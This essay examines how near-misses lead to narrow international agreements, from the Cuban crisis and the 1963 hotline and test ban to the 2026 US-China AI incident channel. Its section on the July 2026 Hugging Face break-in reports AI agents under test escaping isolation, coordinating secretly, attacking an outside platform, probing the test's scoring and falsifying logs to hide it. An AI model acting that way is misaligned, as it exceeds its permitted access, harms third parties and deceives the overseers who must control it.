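# Narrow international agreements after an AI near-miss

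## The Cuban crisis, the 1963 agreements and the idea of pooled development

A narrow international agreement is a deal between states that covers one behaviour or one channel of communication and leaves their competition in place. Rival powers have sometimes made such deals after a near-miss, an event that came close to catastrophe or was widely seen as having done so. The standard example is the pair of agreements that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. In the summer of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments, the "hotline". They also joined Britain in banning some kinds of nuclear test, though all three countries kept their nuclear weapons.

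Governments and researchers now discuss comparable agreements for artificial intelligence (AI). Some people want a much larger step called pooled development, in which several states would give up their rival national projects and build the most advanced AI together in one jointly controlled project. This idea also has a nuclear precedent, a failed American plan of 1946 to put dangerous atomic work under international ownership. People often cite this history in arguments about AI, frequently in a simplified version.

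### The October 1962 crisis

In July 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to place nuclear missiles in Cuba, to deter another invasion attempt after the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites under construction. President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs all wanted an air strike followed by an invasion, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, while other advisers preferred stern warnings. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on television on 22 October. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade legally implied a state of war.

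The two leaders then had to work out each other's intentions by letter, and they did it badly. On 24 October Khrushchev sent an angry letter condemning the quarantine, and Kennedy took it to mean that the Soviet ships were "coming through". Khrushchev had ordered his ships to turn back before he sent it. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) recounts that they were more than 500 nautical miles from the quarantine line when they turned, so the famous account of two navies halting face to face is wrong.

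Two days later Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, proposed that Soviet ships would carry no more arms to Cuba and the United States would declare that it would not invade. The need for Soviet military specialists on the island would then disappear. A messenger took the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time, and the White House received the text about half a day later, at 9:15 p.m. in Washington. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* puts the delay for a message between the capitals at up to twelve hours. The Soviet embassy in Washington had nothing faster. Its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that after handing a telegram to a messenger, the staff could only "pray that he would take it to the Western Union office without delay" (quoted in Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

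On 27 October, before Kennedy had answered the offer, Khrushchev sent another message demanding that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The same day a Soviet-supplied missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers now had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), had to guess what Moscow meant when deciding how to respond. Kennedy replied to the milder letter and ignored the other. His brother Robert told Dobrynin privately that the Jupiters would go soon anyway, so long as nobody presented this as part of the deal.

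By the end of the crisis, both leaders were using the mass media to communicate quickly with each other. Kennedy gave his reply of 27 October to the press as well as to the Soviet embassy. Khrushchev announced over the radio on 28 October that he would dismantle the missiles. In *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), Kennedy accepted "even though the official text has not yet reached me". Two days later Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak party leader, Antonín Novotný, "We were truly on the verge of war", according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

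### The hotline agreement of June 1963

The idea of a direct line predated the crisis. The United States had proposed "rapid and reliable" communications between heads of government in April 1962, as part of a draft treaty on general disarmament. The Soviet Union included something similar in its own draft that July, but only as an inseparable part of its whole disarmament programme. In December, after the crisis, American negotiators in Geneva suggested that the two sides could adopt measures against accidental war one at a time, and on 20 June 1963 the two countries signed a memorandum on the line alone.

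The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, makes each government responsible for maintaining the link on its own territory, keeping it working continuously and delivering messages promptly to its head of government. An annex covers the equipment. The link carried text between teletype machines, which print typed messages sent over a wire. The main circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and each side gave the other four sets of machines for its own alphabet. Messages were encrypted, and each government supplied the code tapes for those it sent.

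The hotline carried written messages, although films have shown a red telephone ever since and the State Department's short history of the crisis calls it a telephone link. According to VOA, the American state broadcaster, the designers chose writing because leaders talking in real time might mishear a translation or lose their tempers. The line opened on 30 August 1963. The first American test message was the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, chosen because it contains every letter of the alphabet.

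The hotline could carry messages faster, but it could not make them clearer. A teletype would have cut the half-day wait for the letter of 26 October, but it would not have helped with the letter of 24 October, which Kennedy misread because Khrushchev had chosen to write defiantly while his ships were already turning round. The memorandum also does not oblige a leader to send a message, or to send a true one. American presidents did use the hotline in later crises, beginning with the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

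### The partial test ban of August 1963

The test ban has a longer history, and the crisis explains less of it. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1953. In March 1954 American scientists tested a bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. They expected a force equal to about eight million tons of TNT and got about fifteen million. Radioactive dust, or fallout, spread far beyond the area they had predicted and gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and to the inhabitants of a nearby atoll. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test later fell on Japan. People in many countries began to worry that fallout would slowly poison the environment and cause genetic damage, and the UN General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on the subject.

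Negotiations on a nuclear test ban began in May 1955, more than seven years before the Cuban crisis. They stalled over verification, or how each side would check that the other was complying. Soviet leaders argued that nobody could hide a nuclear explosion, so a promise not to test would be enough. President Dwight Eisenhower replied that, in a country as large as the Soviet Union, only the largest explosions would be impossible to hide. In 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva and outlined a monitoring system with 170 to 180 listening posts on land, ten on ships, and aircraft to sample the air. They recognised that instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site.

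Data from American underground tests then showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, particularly for tremors below 4.75 on the Richter scale. This strengthened the Western case for on-site inspections. The Soviet Union, which saw inspectors as probable spies, would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory. The United States and Britain held that the number should depend on what instruments could detect. The United States eventually lowered its minimum to seven, which the Soviet Union refused.

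Agreement on a number of inspections, somewhere between three and seven, would not by itself have produced a complete ban. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* also lists disputes over how large an area each team could search, who would sit on the teams, and which tremors would justify a visit. For a time, the Soviet side had also wanted a veto over the system's operations.

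The two sides broke the deadlock by leaving underground tests, the part that needed inspectors, out of the ban. Washington and London had offered such a ban in 1962, but the Soviet Union had turned it down. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev called for one himself. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, the negotiators finished in ten days, and ministers signed the treaty on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

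The parties to the 1963 Test Ban Treaty promised not to set off any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The ban covers explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, because outsiders could not have told them from weapon tests. Underground tests remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The treaty did not set up an inspection body, and France and China never signed it. Article IV, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

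The treaty banned tests based on whether they could be detected rather than how dangerous they were. It covered the three environments that each side thought it could already monitor from outside with its own equipment. Testing continued underground for decades, and a warhead design proved there was as deadly as one proved in the open air. The treaty did deal with the fallout, which the public had been protesting.

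### The Baruch Plan

Seventeen years earlier, the United States had put forward a far more ambitious idea. In the spring of 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal considered how to stop nations from making bombs when the same materials and plants could also serve civilian power. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. The committee proposed a new international authority that would own or run every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and leave harmless work such as medical research to nations.

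The argument for having the authority own uranium plants, rather than only inspect them, was that violations would be easier to prove. If countries may run their own plants, inspectors must show that a plant is secretly serving a weapons programme, which is a question of intent and can be disputed until it is too late. When only the authority may run such plants, any national plant is a violation, so finding one is enough to raise the alarm.

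Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the scheme to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to avoid it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A treaty would ban nuclear weapons, existing ones would be destroyed within three months, and controls would follow.

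The order of steps determined which side would be exposed in the meantime. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would open its territory to an authority with a Western majority and give up its bomb project while the Americans still held a monopoly. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would give up their only advantage in return for a promise. At the end of December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council. Historians still argue about whether a softer version could have succeeded, but Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested their first weapon in 1949.

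The Cuban crisis did not bring the plan back. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev suggested that a common authority should own the bombs or the plants that made them. By then four countries had tested weapons of their own, so no country had a monopoly to hand over. In his letter of 28 October, Kennedy gave priority to the spread of nuclear weapons and "the great effort for a nuclear test ban", and added that the two countries should see whether wider disarmament was possible. The 1963 treaty still names general and complete disarmament in its preamble as the parties' principal aim.

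### What pooled AI development would mean

A modern AI model is a program that developers train instead of writing line by line. In training, computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust its billions of internal numbers until its output improves. The total number of calculations is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability at a given time, and training one takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Deployment means putting a model to use, either by releasing it to the public or by using it only inside the company, which is called internal deployment. Many models now work as AI agents, which take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, with little human input.

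Some analysts worry mostly about criminals or governments using models to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Others worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. Both groups tend to agree that competition makes these risks worse, because a developer that pauses to check its model may fall behind.

Pooled development addresses the competition directly. The closest AI counterpart to the Baruch Plan is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) It proposes a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, share the benefits, and leave specialised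 AI for narrow tasks unrestricted. The paper expressly sets aside whether governments would agree to this, and the Baruch Plan failed because they did not agree.

Other designs pool less. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes several possible bodies, including a partnership of governments and companies that would develop advanced AI and spread access to it, and a joint project for safety research alone. Neither requires a world monopoly. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) draws on the satellite consortium that the United States founded with other countries in 1964, in which Washington began with a majority of the votes. Such an arrangement is easier to imagine because the leading country keeps control. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, and an AI project that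 China stayed out of would leave the main rivalry unchanged.

A full pool would also need extensive verification, because each member has to be sure that the others have not kept a second project at home. Pooled ownership would make the search simpler, as it would have in 1946, since any large training run outside the pool would itself be a violation. Chips could play the role of uranium, since governments can track the ones that train AI models, as McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*. He also notes that many AI technologies are easy to copy once somebody has paid for the innovation, and that private companies lead the work, whereas governments have always tightly controlled nuclear weapons.

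Even writers who take the nuclear comparison seriously often do not propose pooled development. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) likens the current American lead in AI to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. He wants arms control between Washington and Beijing and a joint effort to stop the most capable models from spreading, but each country would keep its own models.

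### The AI counterparts of 1963

The obvious AI counterpart to the hotline is an incident channel, a standing line through which one government can quickly warn or question another about an AI incident. A duty to report such incidents would go further than the 1963 memorandum, which left each leader free to stay silent. The test ban corresponds more loosely to limits on some kinds of training and deployment. This comparison is weaker because the test ban depended on what outsiders could detect. British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that there will probably be no equivalent for the first superintelligent AI.

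Two other proposed measures have no close counterpart in the 1963 agreements. One is a promise that humans, not AI, will decide on any nuclear launch. The other is shared evaluation, in which states exchange methods for testing models or test them together. All of the proposed measures are much smaller than a pooled project, so rivals might accept them after a bad enough scare. They might make a catastrophe less likely, or they might mainly remove the part of the danger that outsiders can see, as the test ban removed the fallout. The effect may differ from one measure to another.

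## Why a near-miss tends to produce narrow agreements

A near-miss gives leaders a reason to act but little time to design an agreement. Kennedy and Khrushchev approved the hotline and the partial test ban within ten months of the Cuban crisis, and their diplomats had been arguing over versions of both since before it began. Neither leader revived the Baruch Plan, a broader proposal for international control of atomic energy. Other accidents have had similar results often enough to suggest that a shock makes agreement possible but favors narrow proposals.

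### From shock to signature

Making a deal with a rival is usually politically risky for a leader, because opponents can call it weakness. After a frightening event, doing nothing is risky too, and for a while a deal becomes the easier choice. This effect fades. The three governments that negotiated the 1963 test ban promised in its preamble to keep negotiating until all nuclear tests ended. States did not adopt a treaty banning all tests, including underground ones, until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

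Because time is short, officials use what they already have, such as old proposals, texts from stalled talks and ideas from unofficial meetings between experts. Most of this material fails one of four tests. A draft has to fit the accident closely enough that leaders can tell the public it deals with what went wrong. Slow messages in October 1962, for example, led to the Washington-Moscow hotline, even though speed had little to do with Kennedy's worst misreading. The draft also has to let each side keep any lead it has. Each government must be able to check compliance without sending inspectors into the other's secret sites. The draft should also need little legislation, because legislatures are slow and support may fade before they vote.

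The hotline memorandum met all four conditions and did not need a Senate vote. The test ban needed one but met the other three conditions once negotiators excluded underground tests from the ban. The Baruch Plan failed the conditions on the lead, inspection and legislation.

These conditions are a generalisation from a handful of cases, and nobody has shown that they hold everywhere. But political scientists have explained why the second and third should matter so much.

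### Why shallow agreements are easy to keep

States keep most of the agreements they sign, usually without anyone threatening to punish them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this record does not show that states would comply as readily with more ambitious commitments, because states often choose agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Some scholars in the early 1990s had concluded from the same record that governments could take on more ambitious commitments and treat any lapses as problems to manage.

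They focus on the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper an agreement is, the more a state gains by secretly breaking it while the others comply, so the threatened punishment has to be greater. The 1963 agreements were shallow by this measure. Neither government had any reason to cut the hotline, and both superpowers exploded more nuclear devices after the test ban than before it, but underground.

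Punishing a violation also depends on detecting it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals seldom negotiate limits, given that arms races are expensive and negotiation could often produce the same result. They argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which must reveal enough about a state's weapons to prove compliance without making the state easier to defeat. Sometimes no arrangement does both. The same information that confirms a limit can reveal other capabilities or show an enemy what to target, according to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*. Soviet leaders weighed this tradeoff over underground tests when they saw on-site inspectors as probable spies.

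AI looks like a hard case for international agreements. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, but this does not always prevent agreements. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that it also matters how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. When the two uses look alike, inspectors must look closely, and if the technology is deeply embedded, they will see much more than they came to check.

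Advanced AI seems to do badly on both counts. The same chips can train a model for drug research or one for attacking computer networks, and one data centre may serve a bank, a laboratory and a defence ministry. An inspector with enough access to rule out a secret training run might also learn how the country's best models work, or how to sabotage them.

### Two games with different temptations

Two simple games show the difference between a narrow agreement and a pooled project. In each cell, the first number is what the United States gets and the second is what China gets. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

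The first game concerns an incident line, which exists only if both countries join. It gives each some protection against misunderstanding. If either stays out, neither gains anything.

| Incident line | China joins | China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **United States joins** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **United States stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The second game concerns pooled development. Here a country can pretend to pool while running a secret project of its own.

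| Pooled development | China pools | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pools** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China joins the line, the United States gets 2 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. If China stays out, the United States gets 0 either way. The same is true for China, so neither country can do better by refusing. Once both have joined, neither has a reason to leave.

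A pooled project is worth more to both countries than an incident line, but unlike the line, it rewards a country for breaking its word. If China pools honestly, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by cheating. If China cheats, the United States gets 0 by pooling and 1 by cheating. The United States does better by cheating in both cases, and China faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

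Monitoring can change this. Let p be the probability that China would detect a secret American project in time to restart its own, which would return both countries to the race and a payoff of 1. The United States can then expect 4(1 − p) + 1p, or 4 − 3p, from cheating. That is less than the 3 it would get from honest pooling if p is greater than one third. This threshold depends heavily on the value of developing the most advanced AI alone. If that were worth 10 instead of 4, p would have to exceed seven ninths, or about 78 per cent. If it were worth 100, p would have to exceed about 98 per cent.

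The belief that one country will win everything is a reason to want a pool, but it also makes pooling harder to police. According to Coe and Vaynman, states are least willing to accept the inspections that would raise p to such levels.

The first table makes the incident line look a little better than it is, because it treats joining as a single act. A government could join, hear about the other side's failures and say nothing about its own. When an agreement obliges each side to report embarrassing events, staying silent may become advantageous, and the game begins to resemble the one in the second table.

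### Three sets of accidents and their agreements

If this mechanism is right, agreements should follow accidents, address the visible failure, and come fastest where officials already have a draft text. Three Cold War cases fit this pattern reasonably well.

| Event | Agreement | Delay | Where the text came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Hotline memorandum, 20 June 1963 | Just under 8 months | American proposal of April 1962 |
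| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Partial test ban, 5 August 1963 | Just over 9 months | Western offer of 1962, after talks that began in 1955 |
| Bomber crashes at Palomares, Spain, January 1966, and Thule, Greenland, January 1968 | US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 30 September 1971 | 5 years 8 months from the first crash, 3 years 8 months from the second | Strategic arms talks that began in November 1969 |
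| Chernobyl reactor explosion, 26 April 1986 | Convention on early notification, 26 September 1986 | 5 months | Voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency issued in 1985 |

Two American bomber accidents show how loose the link between a near-miss and an agreement can be. During the 1960s the United States kept B-52 bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One collided with a refuelling aircraft over Palomares, and another crashed on the sea ice near the American base at Thule. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but in both, conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

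Washington ended the armed flights on its own in 1968, which dealt with the immediate danger. The 1971 agreement dealt with misunderstanding by having each side promise to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch and to tell the other at once about an accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. The two governments reached it only after the arms talks had given them somewhere to negotiate, so the crashes explain its subject better than its date.

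Chernobyl was a disaster, and it counts as a near-miss only in that it could have been far worse. Moscow's silence angered other countries, since Swedish instruments detected the radiation before the Soviet government admitted to an accident. The agreement that followed quickly was therefore about notifying other countries of accidents. A treaty on reactor safety, which was closer to the cause, did not come until 1994 and relied on countries reviewing one another's reports.

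Three successes alone are weak evidence, because anyone who starts from the agreements will miss the alarming events that led to none. On 9 November 1979 a training program made screens at the American air defence headquarters show a large Soviet missile attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter to protest. Seven weeks after the false alarm, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on a strategic arms treaty, and relations got worse for years. A near-miss seems to help only when the two governments are already willing to deal with each other.

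Domestic politics may instead explain the timing. In a 2026 book, Vaynman traces arms control to uncertainty about domestic politics, such as a change of leader or social unrest. Rivals that previously relied on informal understandings may then protect themselves with a lightly monitored agreement, while those that expected to be deceived may take a calculated risk on one with intensive checks. Richard Nixon took office between the Thule crash and the 1971 agreement, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power thirteen months before Chernobyl, so a new leader may have mattered as much as the accident in both cases. The Cuban agreements fit this explanation less well, since Kennedy and Khrushchev had faced each other since early 1961.

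### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The strongest counterexample is the Montreal Protocol, which comes from outside arms control. In May 1985 three British scientists, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that Antarctica's ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, was losing a large share of its ozone every spring. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, before the end of the century. In 1990 they turned the cut into a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

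A frightening discovery does not always lead to a narrow agreement. The Montreal Protocol was a deep one, since it ended a profitable industry that would otherwise have kept growing. The discovery of the ozone hole was also an unusual shock, because scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole when negotiators finished their work.

The protocol still met most of the conditions. Diplomats had a framework ready, because they had signed a general convention on the ozone layer two months before the discovery appeared in print. Negotiators had failed to include CFC limits in the convention, but they had already argued over how such limits might work. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, so governments could check one another mostly through production and trade figures. No country's military strength depended on CFCs. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, publicly backed international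 limits in 1986 and expected to be able to sell substitutes.

The protocol also changed the payoffs by barring members from buying CFCs from countries that stayed outside, so a country could no longer profit by refusing to join and selling to members. In the pooling table, this amounts to lowering the cheat's payoff from 4 to less than the 3 that honest members get. Downs and colleagues would expect an agreement this deep to need a penalty of this kind.

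AI shares one of these advantages, since few companies make the most advanced chips and governments can track many of the sales. But it lacks others, because a country that gives up its best models has no substitute to buy, and many officials in Washington and Beijing think national power depends on those models. The United States restricts China's access to chips to preserve its own lead, and not under any joint rule.

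### US–China talks before the break-in

The events of 2026 are a test case that nobody chose for its outcome. Their background begins with a November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, where President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times.

American and Chinese delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, and the talks went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That November in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep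 AI out of nuclear command, which required neither to give up anything it was known to want. Sullivan urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

That changed in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. People in government and industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, financial institutions and health systems, and Anthropic held it back from general release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had led to quiet talks about reviving the channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. One senior official said the White House wanted a channel like those it already had with China in other areas of intense focus, though its form was "yet to be determined". At the Beijing summit the two leaders chartered boards on trade and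 investment, but they did not agree on the channel until September.

The more ambitious options had almost no support. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that hardly any American policymakers favored formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw the technology as a winner-take-all race. In the pooling table, that view corresponds to a prize nearer to 100 than to 4.

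### The Hugging Face break-in

On 11–13 July 2026 a large group of AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could attack computer systems, and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the outside world. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

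METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents also falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to Reuters reporting carried by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

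Whether this was a near-miss depends on how much weight one gives to what might have happened. It brought nobody as close to disaster as the Cuban missile crisis did in October 1962. The agents and the system they attacked both belonged to American companies, so China was not directly involved. But it was a public case of AI systems working together against their operator's intentions, at a scale the operator did not notice at first. It also showed how a crisis between governments could arise. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in November that if similar agents entered sensitive Chinese or American systems, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes his argument.

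### The September channel and the November "guardrails"

American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks. He named uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026). Both subjects fit the summer's events. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping the technology under human control.

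On 25 September, ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the White House announced that the U.S. and Chinese governments had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and had agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue would next meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports Trump's explanation that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The White House did not say who would run the channel or which incidents it would cover.

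Everything in the September deal met the four conditions. It dealt with incidents, gave away no technology, required no inspections and needed no vote in Congress. Trump had said he did not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, because China remains close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

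Bessent described the channel again at a gala in New York on 10 November, as a way to give rapid warning of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November his government announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing warned the next day that it would retaliate if Washington went ahead.

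Trump and Xi nevertheless met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. China's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention the chip restrictions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two governments had at that point agreed "in principle to explore" a channel for notifying each other. That is weaker than the September wording, in which both governments agreed to establish one.

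Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent said on television that the leaders had also agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

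Reports from early December add little. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), from the German investment site aktiencheck.de, which relies on the South China Morning Post, lists AI regulation among the subjects alongside trade and Taiwan, with tariffs as a possible result, but describes no text for the guardrails. A separate memorandum on preventing military accidents, which Beijing announced after the September summit, is moving slowly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

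### How much the shocks explain

The Hugging Face break-in probably did not produce the September channel. Xi and Biden had discussed a channel in 2023, and Washington took up the idea again in May 2026, two months before the break-in. Alarm over Mythos is a more likely cause, because officials gave it as their reason. That alarm came from a demonstration of what the model could do, not from an accident.

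The summit calendar may explain as much as either event. Citing unnamed sources, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that by 1 July American officials already saw the Miami G20 as a good setting for another meeting between the two presidents. Governments holding four summits in a year need something to announce, and an incident channel with no rules attached is easy to include. The September announcements also covered Chinese purchases of American coal, lower tariffs on some goods and two pandas for an American zoo, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

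The break-in probably gave the idea a concrete subject and made it harder to dismiss. It was more difficult for the Chinese delegation to call runaway AI an academic concern after July 2026 than it had been in 2024. But the record does not show that either government changed its position because of the break-in.

The evidence is better on which proposals were adopted. Two governments with different political systems, alarmed for different reasons, both took up the proposals that did not limit their competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve the discussions. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The November chip restrictions and the rival groupings that each country is building also suggest that the competition was left in place. *Handshakes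 and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, compares these groupings to NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

The guardrails could still undermine this reading. If they become binding limits on training, two rivals will have accepted a deeper agreement after fairly modest shocks, and the rule will need revising. Another promise to talk would fit the rule but only weakly support it.

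### The case for a deeper agreement after a larger shock

Some people think past near-misses are a poor guide because the next one could be much worse. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for the United States to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans staying in control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects deadly mistakes with military AI to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

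Cheating is the better choice in the pooling game only because the cheat expects to control what it builds. Suppose leaders come to believe that a secret project might escape its makers' control and kill everyone, an outcome they value at −10. If q is the chance of disaster, a cheat whose partner honours the deal can expect 4(1 − q) − 10q, or 4 − 14q. That is less than the 3 from a shared project or a joint halt once q is above about 7 per cent. If both governments believed the risk was that high, a halt would resemble the incident line, and each would want to keep to it as long as the other did.

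A larger shock could produce that belief where a small one has not. Leaders might not need elaborate inspections at first. They could begin with a rough temporary halt, checked by satellites, intelligence agencies and records of chip sales, and use the time to build something better. The Montreal Protocol developed similarly, moving from a partial cut to a complete phase-out within five years, although its members could check rivals' trade figures and did not have to worry about secret laboratories.

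The chance of disaster needed to deter cheating depends on how much a country would gain by developing the most advanced AI alone, as well as on the danger. If that gain is worth 10, the chance has to exceed 35 per cent. A leader who thinks that the winner takes everything may accept a very high risk. Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good", and he opposes any global regulation of it. Both governments would also have to change their minds at about the same time, and each would have to know that the other had done so, because a country that halts alone is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

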